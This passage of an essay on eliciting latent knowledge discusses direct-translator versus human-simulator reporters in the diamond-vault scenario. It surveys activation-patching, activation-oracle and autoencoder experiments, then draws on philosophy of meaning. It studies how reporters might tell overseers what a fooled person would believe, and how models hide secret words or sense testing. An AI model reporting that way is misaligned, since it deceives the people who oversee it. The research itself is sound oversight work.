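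To do this, she has to find the activations that represent the diamond, and labeling them that way already requires a judgment about what they mean. She also has to keep the change from reaching the video, since a predictor that represents the diamond as gone will normally forecast an empty pedestal. She could overwrite the forecast, but a cleaner way is to find two plans with identical footage, one that keeps the diamond safe and one in which a thief puts up a screen that rips only after the footage ends. She then copies the state from the second plan into a run on the first. The predictor produces both states on its own, so the reporter doesn't receive a combination that could never arise. No such pair exists in the small vault with the window, so there she would have to force the network into a state it never enters.

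The test can wrongly identify a reporter as a direct translator or as a human simulator. A reporter given activations unlike any in its training may break, and if it then happens to output "no", it will look like a translator. The engineer can check for this by asking about things she hasn't changed, such as whether the lights are on. The patch might also push the reporter towards the word "no" without changing anything about the diamond, so she should also ask "Has the diamond gone?", to which the answer should change to "yes". The opposite error can occur if the predictor stores the diamond's location in several places. If she changes one copy and a direct translator reads another, it will still answer "yes", and she will mistake it for a human simulator.

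### Swapping a thought

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version of this test on a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before it answered "Soccer", its internal state indicated soccer. When they ran the same prompt again and replaced the internal representation of soccer with that of rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

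The swap relies on a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. Let v_s be the direction for "soccer" and v_r the one for "rugby", and let c_s and c_r be the amounts of each in the activations h. The patch exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

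h′ = h + (c_r − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_r)v_r

The researchers repeated this across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, always choosing a replacement outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the replacement moved into the top five.

The prompt was the same before and after each swap, so the change in the answer can't have come from the text. But this is weaker evidence about reporters than it first appears, because the researchers built the directions from their effects on what the model says. They acknowledge that some link between the directions and the model's answers is therefore to be expected. A critic could say that the swap only pushed the model towards saying the word "rugby".

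A further experiment partly answers this. The researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" to its activations on the user's message, it said "lightning" only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. The direction seems to make the concept available for the model to report, rather than just forcing it to say the word.

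However, these experiments have no counterpart to the diamond in the vault. Which sport the model is "thinking of" is a fact only about the network, so nothing could make the report false while the state stayed the same. The reporter and the predictor are also the same network, which learned to speak from its own states, whereas the vault's reporter has to learn from human labels.

The researchers also found that most of what the model represents about a concept has little influence on its reports. They split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens directions capture and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it moved the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without the word "past" appearing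 in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked it about the time of the events. So a predictor could use the fact that the diamond is gone to make its forecasts, while holding that fact in a form that its reports don't draw on.

### Could the reporter have worked from the text?

In a language model, the text and the weights together determine every activation. To vary the state while keeping the text the same, an experimenter must therefore overwrite activations, as in the sports experiment, or change the weights. Early tests of separate reporters did neither, so the reporters' success had a simple alternative explanation.

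*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines reporters that are themselves language models. In the more successful of two methods, developers insert the predictor's activations into a copy of the same model and train the copy to answer questions about them. In a typical test, the predictor receives a text about the United States and the reporter must name the country's currency. The paper compares this reporter with an ordinary copy of the model that receives the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral 8B, the reporter got 61% and the copy without activations got 68%.

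The reporter doesn't receive the text itself, but it may be able to recover it. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary model, which answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, against 79% for the reporter. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, the ordinary model scored 76%, against 84% for the reporter. These results show that the benchmark couldn't detect a reporter that recovers the text and answers from it, though they don't prove that this reporter does so.

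Their other experiments changed the predictor's weights by training it on biographies and interviews about people they had invented. The prompt then contained little more than a name, so the reporter had to read the facts from the predictor's state or guess them. In one version, people's attributes suited their names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes. In the last, they invented the attributes too. The table gives the results for each person's country of origin.

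| What the predictor learned | Copy with text only | Reporter with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up countries | 0% | 0% |

The reporter's 72% looks impressive until shuffling removes nearly all of it. When the predictor had learned the shuffled facts, the reporter's answers matched the original, unshuffled facts better than the ones the predictor had learned. It was apparently recognising a name and answering with a stereotype. (Part of its lead over the other copy in the top row may come from giving shorter answers, since the researchers counted only the first twenty tokens.)

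Li and colleagues then taught the made-up facts to the reporter but not the predictor. A faithful reporter should have scored zero, because the predictor's state didn't contain those facts. The actual reporter scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of this may be guessing, since the researchers limited each attribute to ten or fewer possible answers in a related test, and guessing among ten would give about 10%. But guessing doesn't explain 45%, so the reporter must have picked up the name from the activations and supplied the fact from its own memory.

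This is very close to what the human simulator does. The owner of the vault would believe he was hearing what the predictor knows, but he would be hearing what his reporter knows about diamonds and cameras.

### Asking for what the text leaves out

The experiment that would count in the reporter's favour is the reverse, in which the predictor has information that the reporter lacks and the text doesn't reveal. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran several such tests in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a reporter trained on about a million examples from a wide mixture of tasks, including answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations it receives. They trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary model and then, without further training, used it on copies of that model that had since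 learned something new.

One test used 100 invented people with shuffled attributes, so stereotypes were no help. The predictor's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to answer questions such as what that person's favourite food was. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reporter to about 14% for the full oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The facts about these people were in neither the oracle's training data nor the prompt, so at least some of its correct answers must have come from the predictor's state.

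However, it missed most of the information the predictors had learned. They answered over 80% of such questions correctly when the questions were open-ended, but their accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. The more varied training may explain the improvement on the near-zero scores that Li and colleagues found. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Karvonen and colleagues had to rebuild the dataset from its published description.

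Another test used models that play the game Taboo. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data. A reporter could not find this word by reconstructing the prompt, even perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on twenty such models, each with its own word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

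A reporter that is sometimes right for the right reason isn't necessarily dependable. The oracles often guess wrongly without any sign of doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the question helps. In their version of the Taboo test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least 80% of attempts agreed on, 94.3% of those answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

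Bauer and colleagues also redesigned the training to discourage reporters from relying on the text. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausible to answer from the activations for that text. This change alone raised the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310 on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, and adding their other improvements raised it to 0.435.

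In one test, Bauer and colleagues compared the oracle with its underlying model, which read the whole text instead of activations. Both had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the activations for the last fifty tokens, more than the underlying model scored, but only 1.26 when given just the final activation. This is modest evidence that the activations gave the oracle information that the text did not, or at least made it easier to find. The researchers caution that the language models they use as judges are noisy on open-ended answers, and that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

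### A reporter without human labels

All these reporters learned from answers that somebody could supply, which is where the vault's trouble started. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the answers with a different target. One network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

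‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. By the end, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the verbalizer isn't rewarded for telling the owner what he expects to hear. But it is still rewarded for describing the text, because the reconstructor is built from the early layers of the same model and could recompute the activation if it received the original text word for word. The verbalizer also began its training by imitating summaries of texts. Its descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes include false details about the text, such as a king the passage never mentions.

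The score also does not require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean. If both networks swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" throughout, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this about their training target. To keep the words' usual meanings, they rely on starting both networks from an ordinary language model and penalising the verbalizer for drifting away from normal English.

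They also tested the wording by changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the verbalizer described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's state. In about half of the attempts, the model wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" instead. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had secretly swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", the edited description would not have pushed the model towards mice. The description also can't have merely summarized the text, which doesn't mention a mouse or a rabbit before that point.

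Their evidence about what a model believes is weaker. The descriptions sometimes indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested, although it hasn't said so. The researchers accept that they can't check whether this is true, since "the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". They showed that such descriptions are more common on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less common when someone rewrites a test to look more realistic. But a reporter would produce the same pattern if it only detected whether a transcript looked like a test, without reading the model's suspicions.

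### Reading the wrong part of the state

Even if an experiment proves that a reporter reads the predictor's state, the reporter may be reusing the predictor's model of people, a possibility that Christiano and colleagues raised. Language models have to represent what people believe. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The language model may not encode the correct answer, or it may encode the answer and predict that the character doesn't know it. In the second case, it has to represent both the fact and the character's belief about it.

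A second-hand simulator is a reporter that reads the predictor's representation of what people believe and gives that as its answer. In the vault, the three reporters respond to different changes. Each row of the table changes one thing from "diamond" to "no diamond" and holds the other two fixed.

| What the engineer changes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Second-hand simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
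| The predictor's representation of the diamond | Yes → no | Still yes | Still yes |
| The predicted video | Still yes | Yes → no | Still yes |
| The predictor's representation of what people will believe | Still yes | Still yes | Yes → no |

The fixed-video test can therefore expose a second-hand simulator, but only if the engineer keeps the predicted beliefs fixed as well as the video. Although obvious thefts are the natural source of a "diamond gone" state, because people can label them with confidence, the predictor also represents people in those cases as knowing that the diamond is gone. If she copies that whole state across, the second-hand simulator will switch to "no" under an unchanged video and look like a translator. She needs a theft that fools the people in the forecast, such as one that a trusted operator has planned.

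None of the experiments on trained models fully excludes a second-hand simulator, though those on the quirky models come closest. To answer as Bob, a quirky model has to compute what Bob would say. A probe that read this would have repeated Bob's errors, and most of the middle-layer probes didn't. But Alice is always right, so "what Alice would say" and "the correct answer" are the same on every question, and the probes could have been reading either.

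In the Taboo test, a person who saw the prompt couldn't name the secret word, so the oracle wasn't reporting that person's opinion. But the model's task is to lead the user to the word, so the oracle may have found it by reading the model's representation of what the user should guess. With the invented people, the predictor learned each fact from biographies, so its representation of Maria Silva's favourite food would be hard to separate from its representation of what someone who had read about her would say.

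An experimenter could avoid the problem by choosing a world with no people in it. The Alignment Research Center suggested training a predictor on a grid where a robot pushes rocks and a diamond, two cameras report colours, and a pressure plate reports weight. The robot can trap a robber, or it can let him take the diamond and later fool the sensors with a rock of the right colour and an object of the right weight. The experimenter always knows where the diamond is, which would make the fixed-video test much easier to set up. But a predictor of this grid has no reason to represent human beliefs, so the result couldn't show whether a reporter would avoid using those beliefs if the predictor did represent them. The Center also expected these problems to be easy, because there is little reason to think a human simulator would be simpler to learn in this grid than a direct translator.

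An experimenter could teach a predictor that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza and that all her friends believe it's soup. A reporter that answered "pizza" would not be reading the friends' beliefs, but it might be reading what the experimenter would say, since she knows about the pizza. Any test that scores a report against an answer has this problem, because somebody has to know the answer, and the predictor may represent what that person will say after checking. Only an intervention can distinguish reading the fact from reading the informed person's opinion, by changing the predictor's representation of the fact while leaving its representation of the opinion alone. To do that, the experimenter has to tell apart two internal states that agree in every case she can label.

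## Can systems with the same output differ in meaning because of their causes?

Linguists and philosophers have argued about a similar case since about 1970. Two sets of rules can produce the same sentences, so nobody can choose between them by listening to a speaker. Some people think the speaker still really uses only one of them. If they are right, what happens inside the speaker can determine which rules he uses even when his speech can't. The same might then be true in the small vault with the window, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every input.

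### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that both grammars allow exactly the same sentences and that the boys all end up sounding alike.

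Quine said a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides behaviour if it is one of the causes. He thought a rule could guide only speakers who knew it and could state it. In his example, Danish boys at two schools learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

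Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state it, which is something between fitting and guiding. Quine accepted that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since they can produce endlessly many. He doubted that they also have an unconscious preference between two systems that yield the same sentences. For example, one grammar might divide the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. A linguist can't settle which is right by asking speakers which parts are the real ones, because she doesn't yet know what would make a part "real".

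However, Quine thought the claim would make sense if it were linked to something speakers are disposed to do besides accepting sentences, such as accepting some inferences and not others. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms, but argues that Chomsky didn't.

No rule guides either reporter in Quine's strict sense, because neither needs to be able to state one. An engineer can trace what causes their answers, so she has less need of a speaker's testimony, but she lacks a reason to think that the causes affect what the answers mean. Different grammars caused the Danish boys' sentences, yet "The diamond is in the vault" seems to mean the same thing whichever school a boy went to.

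### Ten names and ten predicates

Gareth Evans (1981) argued in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" that causes can favour one theory of meaning over another, even when the two agree about every sentence. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) sets out and criticises this argument.

Evans used a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. Say that "a" names John, "b" names Harry, "F" applies to bald people and "G" to happy ones. "Fa" then means that John is bald. A theory of meaning for this language starts from axioms, which are basic statements that together fix when each sentence is true. Philosophers have compared three such theories:

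- **Sentence list (100 axioms):** one axiom for each sentence, such as "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald".
- **Words and a rule (21 axioms):** ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates, and a rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named.
- **Words alone (20 axioms):** ten axioms for the names, and ten for the predicates with the rule built into each, such as "'F' joined to any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald".

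All three give the same result for every sentence. Evans asked what could make one of them true of a speaker and the others false.

He didn't think speakers believe the axioms. A rat that has fallen sick after eating a food will avoid it, and its "belief" that the food is poisonous amounts to no more than that. A person with the same belief might avoid the food, keep it from his family, feed it to them, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else he believes and wants. Tacit knowledge that "a" names John is more like the rat's state, since speakers use it only to speak and understand the language.

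Evans therefore treated this knowledge as a disposition, meaning an underlying state that causes the speaker's responses. On his account, someone who tacitly knows the list of sentences has 100 such states, while someone who tacitly knows the theory with axioms for words has 20. Two of those 20 help to explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each helps to explain reactions to ten sentences.

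These accounts lead to different expectations about learning. Someone who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" may understand "Fb" the first time he hears it. We should expect this if he has one state for "F" and another for "b", but not if he has a separate state for every sentence.

They also predict different losses. If an illness destroys the speaker's state for "a", he stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it. If it also destroys his state for "F", he loses 19 sentences in total rather than 20, because "Fa" contains both. If he had a separate state for each of the 100 sentences, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

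Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's neurons would be decisive. Wright thinks instead that evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the neurons people accepted. On either view, patterns of learning and forgetting are the sort of link to behaviour that Quine asked for, and a linguist could observe them without examining anybody's brain.

### Revision and the mirror constraint

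Martin Davies developed the argument in a 1987 paper, and the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains its main example. In the example, a speaker has stored the whole sentence list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when one fails to arrive, the speaker forgets what the cell contained. If the supply fails along the row for "a", he forgets all ten sentences that contain "a". An observer would think he had forgotten a name, but he lost the sentences because the supply failed, and he never knew anything about the name apart from those ten sentences.

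Davies thought the problem was that the plumbing isn't sensitive to the information in the cells, so he also considered how a speaker revises what he knows. Suppose the speaker learns from one sentence that "a" names Jack, not John. If he has a single state for "a", changing it changes how he understands all ten sentences. If he has only the grid, correcting one cell leaves the other nine unchanged, because the plumbing carries only nutrients between them.

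How speakers revise their understanding can even distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from the one with 20, the 5% difference in Davies's title. Suppose people start joining predicates to names to talk about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John was bald. A speaker with a separate rule for joining words, the 21st axiom, revises that rule once and understands all 100 sentences in the new way. A speaker whose rule is built into each predicate could learn the new use of "F" and still understand "Ga" in the old way.

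Davies's mirror constraint requires the speaker to have one state that helps to cause his understanding of several sentences whenever a theory derives the meanings of those sentences from one axiom.

The blog post questions whether revision is any safer than loss. Davies didn't fully explain what makes a state carry information, so someone might invent a case in which revisions also spread in the right pattern for the wrong reason. The post also denies that satisfying the constraint amounts to knowledge, since a speaker can satisfy it without grasping any of the theory's concepts.

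Wright's main objection is more damaging to the hope that causes can fix meanings. He asks why we shouldn't keep the sentence list and add a remark such as "a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains 'a'". The list gives the meanings, and the remark explains the pattern of learning and loss without specifying what "a" refers to.

He also noticed that Evans's theory has 21 axioms but his speaker has only 20 states. The states for names and predicates already dispose the speaker to understand their combinations, so the rule for combining them is redundant. The 20-axiom theory avoids this mismatch, but it doesn't answer the objection about the list.

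Alexander Miller defended the constraint in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997). According to the blog post, he replied to Wright that a theory is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state, if we judge it by whether it yields the right meanings. That seems fair as a point about what to call the theory, but it doesn't explain how the causal structure contributes to the meanings, because the test already takes the meanings of whole sentences for granted. Everyone agrees about those meanings in Evans's language, but they are in dispute for the reporters.

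Wright bases his own proposal on an analogy with homing pigeons. A scientist could write a program that uses what a pigeon senses in an unfamiliar place to work out which way it should fly, then investigate how the bird's nervous system embodies that program. Wright thinks a theory of meaning could relate to a speaker in the same way, without the speaker having a separate state for each axiom. His proposal suits neural networks, where one concept may be spread over many weights. But Wright admits that what it is to "embody" information still needs explaining, and Miller argues that the proposal presupposes the mirror constraint.

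### Which answers would fail together?

The vault's owner could use Evans's method on his reporter if he asked it about more than the diamond. Suppose the vault also holds a gold bar, and he asks whether the diamond is there, whether the gold is there, and whether the lights are on. He asks about ordinary footage, and about footage in which a thief visibly slides a photograph over the lens, takes both valuables and switches off the lights. The photograph shows everything in its place. People can label both kinds of case, so the direct translator and the human simulator have both learned to answer correctly.

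The two systems' correct answers have different common causes. The direct translator's answers about the diamond all depend on the predictor's representation of the diamond and on the function that converts it into the labeller's terms. Its answers about the gold depend on a different representation and a different function. The human simulator works from the footage. Once the photograph slides into place, all three of its answers depend on its conclusion, which the labeller would share, that the camera can't be trusted.

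An engineer can now damage one part of a reporter at a time and see which answers go wrong:

| Reporter | Part that she damages | Answers that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | The function for the diamond's location | Answers about the diamond, with or without the photograph |
| Human simulator | The labeller's concept of a diamond | Answers about the diamond, with or without the photograph |
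| Human simulator | The step that notices the photograph | All three answers, but only when the photograph is there |

If the failures group by subject, the reporter could be a direct translator or a human simulator. If they group by how misleading the footage is, it is probably a simulator, because a direct translator has no step that checks the footage for tricks. The engineer can learn this from cases that people can label, even though the undamaged reporters never disagree on those cases.

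The method works even in the small vault, where the translator and the simulator never disagree. Suppose a gold bar with its own hatch sits on the shelf next to the diamond. The translator reads one node for each object and doesn't rely on a rule about whether to believe what it sees. The simulator reads the view of each object and applies the same rule to both, which is to believe what it sees. If the engineer breaks that rule, the simulator's answers about the diamond and the gold go wrong together.

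Retraining the reporters gives another test. Suppose the labellers become convinced, wrongly, that a harmless flicker in the footage means the picture is false. The engineer retrains each reporter on a few flickering videos, with the question about the diamond labelled "no". The simulator can fit these labels by simulating the labellers' new belief, and it will then probably answer "no" about the gold too. For the translator, the labels contradict the predictor's state, which represents a diamond. It can fit them only by making an exception for the diamond, so its answers about the gold stay the same.

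Neither test is conclusive. A simulator could contain a separate copy of the rule for each object, so that its answers no longer failed together. How far a correction spreads depends on the training method as well as the reporter. Davies's plumbing also has an equivalent in computers. If the weights that produce the answers about the diamond happen to be stored on one memory chip, a fault in that chip will destroy those answers together, whatever they mean.

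### Meaning or only processing?

One could argue from these patterns that the two reporters mean different things by "yes", even where their answers always match. The argument treats the predictor and its reporter as one speaker of English. A word's meaning is what it contributes to all the sentences that contain it. So if a speaker has one state that contributes to all his answers about diamonds, a theory with one axiom for "diamond" captures this common cause, which a list of his answers leaves out.

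In the small vault, one theory is that "yes" means the object is on the shelf. A second is that it means a person who looked would say the object was on the shelf. When stated in full, the second theory needs an axiom about what people conclude from what they see, and uses it for both the diamond and the gold. The simulator has a part that corresponds to this axiom, but the translator doesn't. The mirror constraint therefore rejects the second theory for the translator and favours it for the simulator, although both theories predict the same answers on every input. If that is right, Quine's rival manuals don't all fit the facts equally well, because some have a structure that the speaker lacks.

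Wright's objection also applies to the reporter. Someone could list the reporter's answers and add that a single part helps produce the ones about the diamond and the gold. They would capture the same facts about damage and revision without making any claim about meaning.

The argument also depends on stating the rival theory with an extra axiom. A better rival says that d₁ = 1 means "the diamond will be in view", and treats the node for the gold in the same way. It needs one axiom for each node and none about people, so it has the same structure as the theory on which d₁ = 1 means "the diamond is on the shelf". Any damage that removes the diamond axiom from one theory removes the matching axiom from the other. The mirror constraint can rule out a theory with the wrong number of parts or the wrong connections between them, but it can't distinguish between two theories whose parts match one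 for one.

The Danish boys suggest a broader objection, that differences inside a speaker don't matter to meaning at all. The philosopher Michael Dummett held something close to this. In a passage Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved as a speaker does, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning as we do a person, however different its internal mechanisms.

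But the boys differ only in how they put sentences together, and presumably they all decide whether to say "rabbit" by looking for one. A closer parallel to the reporters would be one boy who looks for the rabbit and another who works out what his teacher would say. Even then, we might not conclude that the second boy is talking about his teacher. People who can't tell gold from brass rely on a jeweller, and they still mean gold. But they would take back what they had said if the jeweller turned out to be wrong, whereas the simulator would go on repeating the labeller's mistake. This makes it more natural to read the simulator's "yes" as a prediction of her opinion. In the small vault, however, the labeller is never wrong, so the simulator has no mistakes to repeat.

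### A machine that looks up its answers

The famous argument against Dummett's view in Ned Block's paper is about whether a machine has thoughts at all, which seems to come before the question of what its thoughts mean.

Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences could be typed in that time, and a large team of programmers lists every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence in that string. After each new remark, it does the same with the strings that match the whole conversation so far.

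This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build the machine. In one estimate Block considers, each of 100 sentences in a conversation could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. He also denies that his conclusion is unfair to minds unlike ours. He accepts that Martians might reason by very different internal methods and still be intelligent, and claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligent.

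If Block is right, internal causes matter to whether there is any thought behind an answer, but it doesn't follow that they matter to which thought it is. On his view, the lookup machine has no thought behind its answers because its processing is so elementary. The human simulator runs the labeller's whole inference, so in the test case its processing is as rich as hers.

Block's argument is also weakest in the small vault with only the diamond, the one case where the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every answer and only their mechanisms could make a difference. A lookup table for the answers needs just four rows there, and the predictor's own calculation is hardly more sophisticated. If elementary processing rules out thought, then the predictor has no thoughts for the direct translator to translate, and Block's test gives the translator no advantage.

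Another of Block's examples is much closer to the human simulator. A robot looks and acts exactly like you, but instead of a brain it has a computer with a description of your psychology. When somebody asks "Who is your favourite philosopher?", the computer deduces from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block then replaces the computer with a small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, of how your mind works. The man can produce the noise "Heraclitus" at the right moment without understanding the question or the answer. Block suggests that the robot simulates your thinking without having your thoughts, though he says his argument for this is incomplete and warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

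On this view, the human simulator's "yes" expresses no belief of its own about the diamond. But the direct translator needn't have beliefs about the diamond either. It may be more like another of Block's examples, a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because an intelligent person is at the other end.

The comparison explains why the owner would prefer the translator, whose answers do come from the predictor. But knowing that the translator's answer comes from d₁ doesn't tell the owner whether d₁ stands for the diamond or for the view, just as someone who overhears a radio conversation in an unknown language knows where the words come from but not what they mean.

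### Can a mechanism make a mistake?

A translation can be wrong, so a mechanism can make something a translation only if it allows for error. Saul Kripke argued that mechanisms alone can't allow for error. He made the objection in a long footnote in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and expanded it in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016) explains it in *Kripke on Functionalism*, using a transcript of the lecture.

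Suppose a machine seems to multiply. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the ordinary product when the numbers are smaller than some enormous N, and zero otherwise. If N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever give the machine numbers large enough to show which operation it performs. We can't settle the question by saying that it would give the product of even those numbers if it never wore out or broke down, because a machine malfunctions when it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and its physical state doesn't include what it is supposed to do. If it printed zero for numbers above N, it would be malfunctioning as a multiplier but working correctly as a nultiplier.

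The designer's intentions determine what an ordinary calculator computes. Kripke argued that they can't do this for a machine that fell from the sky, or for a human brain, which no engineer designed. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) presents his objection as a consequence of his better-known argument that a speaker's dispositions can't determine what he ought to mean by a word.

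Some philosophers reply that a malfunction interferes with a disposition the system still has. A poison is still deadly to someone who has taken the antidote, even though it doesn't kill him. Similarly, a tired person might still have a disposition to multiply correctly, which his tiredness masks. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2007), argue that this reply fails for people, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person himself. It is then hard to say why the correct answers reveal his real disposition and the errors don't.

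The reply works better for a network, because an engineer can separate its weights from the computer that runs them. If a reporter gives an odd answer, the engineer can copy its weights to another computer and ask again. If the answer changes, the hardware was at fault, judged by what the chip's designers meant it to do. The engineer also doesn't need to worry about numbers too big for anyone to test. Videos of a fixed size and length have a finite number of possible pixel patterns, so the weights determine an answer for every input the reporter could receive. Stabler (1987) defends computational accounts more generally in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that a very minor addition to the standard account of physical computation escapes Kripke's objection without circularity.

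These replies establish which function the reporter computes, but an error can also come from the weights. Suppose training produces a translator that looks for the diamond by checking every point in the vault except those in one corner. When the predictor represents the diamond as lying in that corner, the reporter answers "no", whatever computer it runs on. With the same weights, that answer could be either a mistaken report of whether the diamond is in the vault or a correct report of whether it is in the vault but outside that corner.

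Using training as the missing standard would favor the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Training selected weights for matching the labels, including the mistaken ones, so by that standard the human simulator never malfunctions, while the direct translator sometimes does. The case for this standard also rests on a disputed comparison, that training gave the reporter a purpose much as natural selection gave the heart one. Burgess doubts that selection gives hearts a purpose, as opposed to an effect that helped animals survive.

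The owner's intentions are a better standard. He had the reporter built to tell him whether the diamond is in the vault, so skipping a corner is a mistake, and so is repeating what a deceived person would say. This is compatible with Kripke's objection, because the reporter is an artefact with a known purpose. The predictor's hidden nodes have no such standard. Its developers intended it to forecast footage, so they can judge its forecasts by that purpose, but they never intended any node to stand for the diamond. So nobody's purpose determines whether d₁ in the small vault is supposed to match the diamond or the view.

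## Does identifying the mechanism already assume a translation?

An engineer can find out which nodes a reporter uses without knowing what any of them means. Activation patching might show her that the reporter's answer depends on node 38. But to tell the vault's owner that the reporter reads the predictor's belief about the diamond, she has to identify node 38 as that belief, which is itself a translation.

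She could defend it in several ways, but each relies on another translation. She could cite a probe on node 38 that predicts people's labels, but those labels fit "what a person would say" just as well. If she shows that changing the node turns the reporter's "yes" into a "no", she is relying on the reporter's English, which she was trying to check. She could build a second reporter to describe the node, but then she would need to know whether that one is a direct translator.

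The regress is a problem only if it never reaches something she can settle independently. It might stop at the labelled answers, if there are enough of them to leave only one possible dictionary, or at the network's structure, if that structure matches only one algorithm.

### A dictionary that makes every answer true

Suppose training could guarantee a reporter that always translates. The reporter has a dictionary that pairs English sentences with states of the predictor, and it answers "yes" to a sentence exactly when the predictor is in the paired state. Training could still select the wrong dictionary, because it selects by how well a dictionary reproduces the labels.

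In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each term in a set of sentences, and many interpretations can make the same sentences true. The labelled answers are such a set, and training is a search for an interpretation, built from the predictor's states, that makes as many of them true as possible. Unlike a person whose words are being translated, the predictor can't object that it meant something else.

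Three nodes are enough to show what can go wrong. Say that n₁ is 1 when the predictor represents the diamond on its pedestal, n₂ is 1 when it represents the lights as on, and n₃ is 1 when it represents an egg in the guard's lunchbox. People label four cases for the question "Is the diamond there?", and in the fourth a false image fools them:

| Case | n₁ (diamond) | n₂ (lights) | n₃ (egg) | Label |
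|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

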